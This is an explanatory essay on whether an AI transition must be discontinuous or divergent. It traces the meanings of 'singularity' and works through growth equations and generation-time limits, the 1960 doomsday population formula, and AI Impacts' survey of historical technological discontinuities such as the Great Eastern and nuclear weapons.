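# Must an AI transition be discontinuous or divergent? Takeoff speed and the idea of a singularity

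## The question and where the word "singularity" came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when machines at least as intelligent as people change human life so fast, or so deeply, that the past is little guide to what follows. Writers on the subject disagree about almost every part of that description. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit or a function is undefined. Applied to AI, it suggests that once machines think as well as people do, progress must become infinite, or at least happen all at once. The question here is whether that is true.

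The machines at issue are digital minds, which are minds that run on computers. Engineers might build one as an AI system, or copy one from a particular person by whole brain emulation, which means making a computer model of a brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Whether such a mind would be conscious is a separate question. "Human-level" means able to do the intellectual work of human professionals across nearly all fields.

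The question is practical in 2026. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which the heads of AI laboratories discuss publicly. A government that expects this process to take a weekend will prepare differently from one that expects it to take fifteen years.

### How the word collected its meanings

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the idea in print in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The modern sense, which involves machine intelligence, comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge for a symposium sponsored by NASA.

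Vinge made two claims, one about pace and one about foresight, and later writers have often kept only one of them. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that greater-than-human minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". On foresight, he wrote that our models must be discarded at the singularity, and he reported that science fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

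Vinge does not claim that progress becomes infinite. He writes of an "exponential runaway" and speculates about time scales from months down to hours. Ever shorter steps add up to an unlimited rise by some fixed date only if they shorten quickly enough, and he gives no figures for how quickly they would shorten.

In a 1998 collection of responses, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the concept into Verticality (an extremely steep rise in the rate of progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and asked which of them defined the word. The answer determines whether steep progress and superintelligent machines would count as a singularity if people could foresee much of what came next. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some writers had built Unpredictability into the definition, because anyone who believed that nothing can be known about the world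 afterwards would have no reason to try to steer towards a good version of it. His objection still holds. Unpredictability is also a fact about forecasters, who can fail to foresee what comes next whatever the shape of the growth curve.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He explained the mathematical sense with the function y = 1/x, whose value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, but did not apply that sense to technology. Growth rates would "remain finite", he wrote, with "no discontinuity, no rupture", and only people who had not merged with their technology would see a break. He also wrote that technology would appear to expand "at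 infinite speed", so a reader could understandably have taken him to mean infinite growth. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil again calls the word a metaphor and predicts the event, a merger of human brains with AI, for around 2045.

The meaning later spread further. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that Singularity University, which has run courses since 2008, uses the word for more or less any rapid disruption by a new technology, such as digital photography. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature. One of them, the inflexion point, is the moment when growth begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of the popular image. Another, "infinite progress", is a rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find this plausible; the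 possible exception he found was the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Philosophers also use the word without implying infinity. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) attacks the hypothesis that self-improving artificial agents will soon outstrip ordinary human intelligence by several orders of magnitude, which would be a very large and fast but finite gain.

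Sandberg also saw that the confusion leads some critics to ignore the whole idea as unphysical. They assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, which almost nobody claims.

### Naam's softer singularity

The clearest statement of the difference comes from a sceptic, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a guest essay published early in 2014, he observes that the popular meaning of "singularity" had changed. A decade earlier, people had meant either a "hard takeoff", in which each machine builds a smarter one in less time until the steps take microseconds, or an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which an outside observer cannot see. By the time he wrote, they increasingly meant only the creation of digital minds, which he calls the softer singularity. Hertling (2014) soon replied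 with a friendly rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*.

Naam accepts nearly all of the softer version. He believes that people can build such minds, either by designing software or by uploading brains, since nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy forbids it. He says the arrival of digital intelligences that reason at or above human level would be "a pretty tremendous thing", even if they had no easy way to make themselves more and more capable in less and less time. He objects only to calling it a singularity, because it would not be a division by zero, an event horizon that nobody can see past, or a vertical asymptote, which is a vertical line that a curve keeps approaching but never touches.

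Two of Naam's three denials are about quantities and one is about knowledge, which matches Bostrom's division. The distinction doesn't depend on Naam's definition of digital minds as sentient and self-motivated. It also doesn't depend on the parts of his essay that are now outdated, such as his view that very little work on strong AI was under way because companies had no incentive to do it. Several of the world's largest companies have since made human-level AI their stated goal.

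George Dvorsky and Naam debated the word "singularity" in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. Naam argued that if nothing goes to infinity, people should stop using a word that means infinity. Dvorsky, who expects machine superintelligence and takes its dangers seriously, answered that no one claims a leap from zero to infinity, only that machine intelligence will go from zero to a very high value fairly quickly. By the end Dvorsky also wanted to retire the word, and their remaining dispute was about speed.

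### Doubling times

Most of these arguments rely on exponential growth, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its size and so always takes the same time to double. Kurzweil's illustration is a lake with lily pads. Suppose the pads double every three days and now cover 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 per cent. Three days later they cover 1/64, and nobody notices. They cover half the lake on day 18 and all of it on day 21. An owner who was away for those three weeks would think the pads had spread suddenly, though their percentage growth rate never changed.

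A percentage growth rate and a doubling time give the same information. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, converts between them in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A bank balance growing at 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3 per cent doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, implies growth of about 60 per cent a year. All three quantities grow exponentially and are finite at every date. Felten points out that a literal singularity would require the doubling time to keep shrinking and go to zero.

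He adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. This is an overstatement, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the post. Human population growth rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, so the doubling time fell a thousandfold. But Christiano did not expect growth rates to keep rising forever either, and a thousandfold fall still left the doubling time well above zero.

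Using machines to help design better machines does not automatically shorten the doubling time. Naam's example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and many of its own processors to design the next processors. This feedback loop helped drive Moore's law for decades, while the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Feedback can therefore produce a plain exponential, but people remained essential to Intel's loop, so the same may not hold when digital minds do their work.

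An exponential also has no special moment in it. Kelly made this complaint about Kurzweil's charts in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. On ordinary axes, exponential growth seems to go vertical at the right-hand edge of the chart. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and the curve seems to go vertical at the new edge instead. Anyone who drew the same chart in 1800 could have concluded that the singularity was about to happen then. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that the curve looks the same everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the "knee of the curve" in his own book. But he argued that the consequences of growth differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet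 later grew from 10 million to 80 million at the same rate, the effects were far wider. Kelly is right that the curve has no threshold, but there may still be several in its effects on the world, as Kurzweil argued.

### Four properties under one word

Apart from the loss of foresight, most of what people have meant by a singularity can be described by four properties. A change is *transformative* if it alters society or the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however long it takes. It is *fast* if it takes little time by a stated measure. For AI, the relevant period is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI, or an AI-driven economy, far beyond that level. A change is *discontinuous* if it jumps above the earlier trend on a named measure. The size of the jump is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrive at once. A change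 is *divergent* if a model of it reaches infinity at a finite date.

The Industrial Revolution had the first property and none of the others. It remade Britain over about three generations, and for much of that time, by most estimates, income per person grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Kelly offers two older examples, language and writing, which changed everything about human life but would have felt like ordinary continuity to the people acquiring them.

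Technologies often change quickly without transforming the economy. Digital cameras replaced film in everyday use in little more than a decade, which was fast by industrial standards and disastrous for film manufacturers, but barely affected the wider economy. Discontinuous jumps can matter just as little. For centuries, builders had raised the record for the world's tallest structure by a few metres at a time. When the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it was nearly twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. That was a large discontinuity in the height of the tallest structure, but economic historians don't date a new era from it.

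For AI, the combination that matters most is change that is transformative and fast but neither discontinuous nor divergent. History has no clean example, so this one is hypothetical. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years, so it takes about 234 years, or ten doublings, to become 1,024 times larger. If the doubling time shortened gradually to one year over a couple of decades and then stayed there, output would grow 1,024-fold in the next ten years. Output would never jump or become infinite, yet the whole change could fit between a person's birth and the end of their schooling. This is roughly the kind of future Kurzweil describes, and showing that infinite growth is impossible would not rule it out.

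Unlike the other three, divergence is a property of a model, and the thing being modelled may not diverge. If each flight of a bouncing rubber ball lasts half as long as the one before (one second, then half a second, then a quarter), the flights add up to two seconds. In the model, the ball bounces infinitely many times in those two seconds, and the number of bounces per second grows without limit. But within a dozen bounces, the real flights would be shorter than the time rubber needs to spring back, so the model no longer applies and the ball comes to rest.

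## When growth reaches infinity in finite time

Growth diverges when successive doublings, like the flights of the bouncing ball, shorten so quickly that their total time stays finite. Most models of self-reinforcing growth use a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A doubles the yearly gain if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

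Suppose A starts at 1. If p equals 1, the solution is the exponential A = e^(kt), which doubles every 0.69/k years for ever. If p is below 1, the solution is

A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

which is a power of time. With p = 1/2, for instance, A ends up growing as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If p is above 1, the solution is

A = 1 / (1 − (p − 1)kt)^(1/(p − 1))

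As t approaches the date t* = 1/((p − 1)k), the term in the outer brackets shrinks to zero and A goes to infinity. A is finite at every earlier date, and the solution does not continue past t*.

Any exponent above 1 produces an infinity in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised that an exponent of 2 did so, then showed that exponents much closer to 1 do too. With k set to 1, the infinity comes at time 1 for p = 2 and at time 100 for p = 1.01. It comes later as p falls, and disappears only at p = 1. For a long time the curve for p = 1.01 is also hard to tell from an exponential. At time 10 it is at about 38,000, compared with 22,000 for the exponential. At time 50, halfway to its infinity, it has passed 10^30, so almost any real quantity would have hit some limit by then.

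These results extend to processes that don't follow the equation exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if growth is always at least kA^p for some p above 1, A reaches infinity no later than t*. If growth is always at most kA^p, with p no greater than 1 and k bounded, A does not reach infinity in finite time.

### Computers that design faster computers

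The best-known application to AI goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper of August 2026. Computers double in speed every two years while people do the design work. Then AI researchers, running on those same computers, take over. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. Speed follows the curve

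A = 1/(1 − t/4)

which is 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3, 8 at year 3.5 and infinite at year 4. It solves the growth equation with p = 2 and k = 1/4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, so the computers are 32 times faster after 3.875 years. The next doubling would have taken about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every one after it. The computers are about 90 times faster than at the start by year 4, and about 370,000 times faster by year 5. This growth is exponential and far steeper than Moore's law, but it never reaches infinity.

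Solomonoff's own model also included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it, and that it falls faster in proportion to the size of the research community once purchased AI researchers join. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much computing capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, he calculated that growth would reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51, so a hundredfold cut in money made the wait less than five times as long. He did not expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that his equations depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.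 He settled instead on a growth factor of at least 100 in about 11 years.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that equal additions to the world's knowledge multiply computer speed by equal factors. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, speed reaches infinity in finite time. If people and computers both contribute, growth looks exponential for a long time before speed diverges. Moravec called this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and also tried weaker assumptions. Speed grew exponentially when it was proportional to knowledge, but it still reached infinity in finite time when it was proportional to the square of knowledge.

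The programmer Hal Finney questioned this kind of feedback in a message that the economist Robin Hanson (1999) answered in *Re: Hans Moravec*. Finney thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more machines would waste effort. If returns diminish enough, p falls to 1 or below and growth no longer reaches infinity in finite time. The objection therefore depends on the value of p, which researchers can try to estimate.

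### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In his post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. That was too strong, since a singularity follows from the stated assumptions of the models above, though their creators did not think those assumptions would hold all the way to the singularity. He added that even super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, need not produce a singularity. He was right about this, although the equation dA/dt = kA^p offers no example, because all of its super-exponential solutions diverge.

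Ord separates the two with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of the current level. Crossing a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. In the same way, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years, and the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f stays positive, so that growth doesn't stall, A diverges at t* when this integral is finite and otherwise remains finite at every date. For f(A) = A^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, which agrees with the solutions above.

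If instead f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral up to level A grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of A. This is extremely slow (at A = 10^100 it has reached only about 5.4), but it has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. Log A grows exponentially, so the number of digits in A doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten years it has about a thousand digits. If the logarithm is squared, A again reaches infinity in finite time, as Moravec had also found in 2003. Ord compares a range of such equations, some of which are shown here without constants; t* is the date when A reaches infinity.

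| Gain per year, f(A) | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

The curve in the last row diverges but lags behind all the other diverging curves until the final instant. So we can know that a curve diverges and still know little about how fast it grows beforehand.

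The equation dA/dt = A log A could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to log A, as the others multiply and share results. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because it avoided infinite knowledge in a finite world. But the range between exponential and diverging growth is narrow, and a little duplicated work could push growth out of it. Ord says he would have treated this range as an interesting footnote if he had not also considered how long each round of improvement takes.

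### Rounds of improvement take time

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back at once. Real feedback is slower, because people or machines must design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot diverge. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². A then goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. The matching differential equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity at the end of the first round, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. A minimum generation time also rules out divergence, because growth can be no faster than if every round took the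 minimum.

If rounds can keep getting shorter, infinity is possible again. Ord's theorem says that A diverges if and only if two conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds finish before some date;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Exceeding one condition by a huge margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. Their sum has no limit, so A is still finite at any given time, even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. Now suppose the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and let A gain 1 unit in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The total gain has no limit and the rounds add up to about 101 years, so A reaches infinity by then. Yet after 50 years A has gained only about 69 units, or little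 more than one a year.

Growth can therefore diverge only if the generation time shrinks. A shrinking doubling time is weaker evidence of divergence. Felten's condition, that the doubling time must go to zero, holds for every diverging curve, but it also holds for some curves that don't diverge, such as those where the generation time is fixed and the factor by which each round multiplies A rises without limit. Generation time and doubling time are easy to confuse in Solomonoff's example because each round is exactly one doubling.

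The theorem is elementary, and the reasoning is hard to fault. The conclusion also holds if AI research has no distinct generations because many teams improve many parts of a system at once. Ord handles this case by putting a delay into the differential equation, so that today's growth depends on the level of A some time ago. A fixed delay prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time, just as a fixed generation time does. Growth therefore stays finite if every useful path from one improvement to the next takes at least some minimum time.

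No measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will diverge. Both the integral and the sums depend on what happens as A or the number of rounds goes to infinity, and a finite record covers only the beginning. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure is about 310 times larger after a year and is still finite at every later date. Yet many economists' models would treat the first three months as the start of a diverging curve. Evidence that growth rises more than in proportion to A should raise our estimate of the chance of divergence only somewhat, and near the borderline the noise in measurements of AI capability would hide the difference. Ord suggests tracking generation times directly and requiring the leading AI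 laboratories to report them.

### Infinities on the measuring scale

All of this depends on what A measures, and some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. One example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks and fails at 10 per cent of them, so that it averages ten hours of work per failure. If its makers reduce the failure rate by one percentage point a month, the mean time between failures is 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. After t months it is 10/(1 − t/10) hours, a curve with the same shape as the four-year curve above. The failure rate, however, has fallen in a straight line, and at ten months the system stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

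Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears under another. Physicists took decades to establish that an infinity in the equations for the edge of a black hole was of this type. Ord applies the idea to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might do far harder work.

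Changing the scale can also alter whether growth looks exponential. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Whether growth diverges depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. The exception is a scale with a maximum. Jafari and colleagues define a singularity mainly as capability going to infinity, but their proposed scale measures how close a system's errors are to the lowest possible. If those lowest values are real, the scale has a finite maximum, so capability measured on it could not go to infinity.

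### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

World population is the best test of a diverging curve, because it followed one for centuries and the predicted date of infinity has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, three engineers at the University of Illinois, started from a difference between people and other animals. Animals compete more as they multiply, so crowding slows their growth. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

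N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the terms used above, the growth exponent is about 2.01, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The typical error was only about 7 per cent. The fraction .87 corresponds to 13 November, which happened to be a Friday, but the margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. The formula was already absurd if anyone ran it far enough into the past, since it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

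The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960 and 27 billion for 2020. According to Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024), the actual population was about 3 billion in 1960 and 8 billion in early 2024. The formula's figure for 2020 was therefore more than three times too high.

The formula's failure took decades to show. In the 1970s and 1980s it did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Stuart Umpleby's list of the follow-up articles in *Science* includes one from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK says population fell behind the formula around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, close to the actual number, so population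 fell behind at about that time.

The growth rate had left the curve much earlier. To stay on it, population growth had to pass 2 per cent a year in 1977 and 3 per cent in 1993, but it peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent and then fell. Growth during the peak years had put population ahead of the formula, and it stayed ahead until the 1990s, so anyone who watched only the number of people would have noticed the change about fifteen years late.

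Better medicine, hygiene and food supplies had raised population growth by keeping more children alive, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Growth then slowed, not because people starved or ran out of room, but because parents who could expect their children to survive had fewer of them. Canal 26 (2026) also cites the spread of education and the move to cities. The formula assumed that larger and better-organised societies would always turn their advantages into faster population growth, and they stopped doing so. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly without such central control. Population is still growing, but the United Nations projection that Origo cites has it peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084.

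A curve's fit alone doesn't show why population growth slowed. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an adjustable version of the curve, attributes the model's failure to its neglect of finite resources. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a term that slows growth as the population rises. The corrected curve fits reasonably well, but it would fit whether growth slowed because resources were scarce or because parents wanted smaller families. The first post also notes that moving doomsday to about 2100 and adjusting the exponent gives a fairly good fit. Willms reached a firmer result by adding the data since 1960. The extended data no longer supported the original model, and he proposed curves that level off instead.

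UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported that the collapse predicted for 13 November 2026 had not happened. Like several other reports, it called the 1960 model exponential, but an exponential model would not have predicted a doomsday. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster, the model's main creator, did not really believe the population would become infinite.

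### What brings such growth to an end

Some limits on growth come from physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and growth that depends on matter or energy must eventually slow to that pace. Physics also limits information storage. Sandberg's 2009 survey of singularity models gives a maximum of around 10^43 bits for one kilogram of matter within a one-metre radius. A laptop of that weight with a one-terabyte drive stores about 10^13 bits, which is about 100 doublings below the limit. At one doubling a month, storage would reach the limit in a little over eight years. Growth can therefore reach even an enormously high limit soon if it is fast enough.

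Practical limits would probably come first. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible program. Training data lacks much of what people know but have never written down. Even an explosion that runs its full course might therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence, and one that started from a different technology might stop at a different level.

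Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that feeds it tasks and passes on its output, in seconds. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements to make unless the slower loops advance too. Sandberg (2018) also found that communication and sensing have already reached their physical speed limits, while processors are still far from theirs. Rounds of improvement that wait for distant machines or physical experiments will therefore shorten less than rounds that involve only computing.

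The effect depends on what the limit restricts. A ceiling on A makes the curve level off, while a maximum yearly gain turns it into a straight line and a maximum percentage rate turns it into an exponential. Ord combines some of these into a sequence of phases, on the assumption that each round improves AI by a constant factor:

0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
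1. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
2. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

A diverging equation could describe the second of these phases well and be wrong about everything after it. Modellers give much the same reply to the complaint that infinity is impossible. Sandberg observes that economists have tended to choose equations that cannot produce an infinity. He cites two who required knowledge to stay finite at every future date and never to have started from zero at any past date. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, an exponent above 1 breaks the first rule and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, which leaves only the exponential. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all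 time. A model that diverges may fit present growth better than an exponential does, and the infinity then marks a date before which something left out of the model must take over. The 1960 population formula, for example, described many centuries of growth before something else took over.

*Comments on Vinge's Singularity* includes the remark that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. That is true, but the term may have very little effect until near the end. Adding a ceiling of a million times the starting speed to the four-year curve changes the equation to dA/dt = (A²/4)(1 − A/1,000,000), and speed never goes to infinity. It passes half a million times the starting speed about 25 minutes after the original model reaches infinity. With the one-month floor on doubling times instead of the ceiling, it gets there about a year after the original model reaches infinity.

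The reply weakens the modellers' position, because they cannot use a model that will fail at some unknown point to predict how far growth will go before it does. But ruling out infinite growth is also a poor test of safety. Jafari and colleagues propose to certify AI development as safe when power, memory and data limits guarantee that growth cannot diverge, and a system whose capability doubled every month would pass that test. Ord points out that growth need not be super-exponential to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

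## What counts as a discontinuity, and whether AI would jump near human level

A growth curve can jump even if it never goes to infinity. A technology would then arrive years before the earlier trend had led people to expect it, even if growth were modest before and after the jump. Whether a jump has happened depends on what we measure and how we extend the earlier trend.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is the best-known attempt to count such jumps in past technologies. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, began the study and kept extending it until 2020. The study measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the old rate progress has moved. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity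 is 95 years.

### The trend and the measure

The *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the trend in the Royal Navy's largest warships. If that trend was exponential, the ship was about 400 years early. But warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on how size is measured. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the project, Grace (2020) remarks that the gap could hardly have been bigger, since the curve had only about that many years left before it reached infinity.

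So the better-fitting curve nearly removes the jump, but it predicted later growth very badly. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures of size, nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which opened in 1858, carried 98 words in 16 hours. Messages had previously gone by ship, which took more than a week. For 140-character messages, AI Impacts finds a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was no advance for long reports.

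The Eiffel Tower was a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, a record that had barely moved since the pyramids. It was a discontinuity of 54 years in the height of the tallest structure standing at the time, because taller buildings had fallen down over the centuries and cathedral spires had recently been setting new records on that measure.

Some jumps are true by definition. Any new product takes the number of such products from zero to one, which by this method is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes these cases, along with measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what "human-level AI" means here.) The first human-level system will certainly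 be a jump in the number of human-level systems, whether or not it is a jump in anything people care about.

### Thirty-eight trends

The researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for suddenness, offered the public a bounty for suggestions, and gathered data on measures related to each one, so their cases were not a random sample. This gave them 21 case studies and 38 trends. They counted any jump of at least ten years, called it large if it reached a hundred years, and called it robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

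Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust ones:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable, and the second, in 1866
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air
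- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

The team deliberately looked for jumps, so twelve in 38 is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate for technology in general. Some of the underlying data are also unreliable. Grace expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

On average, a trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years, but these jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. They also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and from the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace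 calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Most of the jumps were in product features rather than in measures of how well a product served its purpose. The team classed 16 trends as product features, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the study's 88 jumps. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. These had two jumps, neither of them large.

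Only two of the trends concerned AI. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, didn't produce a ten-year jump in the contest's error rate either, although there were only two earlier years to compare it with.

### The atomic bomb by weight and by price

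Nuclear weapons are the most often cited example of a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* first measures them by energy per kilogram, relative to TNT. Chemical explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this measure over about a thousand years, and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki reached about 4,500. Explosives had doubled in power twice in a thousand years and then doubled eleven more times at once, which by a rough estimate puts the bomb more than 5,000 years ahead of the trend. The fuller calculation gives about 7,000 years, and other ways of extending the trend still give more than 3,000.

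They also compared prices in 2014 dollars. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT it replaced, or about $111,000 with the Manhattan Project's costs spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same energy about $5,600. These figures understate the cost of the older explosives because they cover only the material, not the rest of the shell. Even allowing for this, the atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper.

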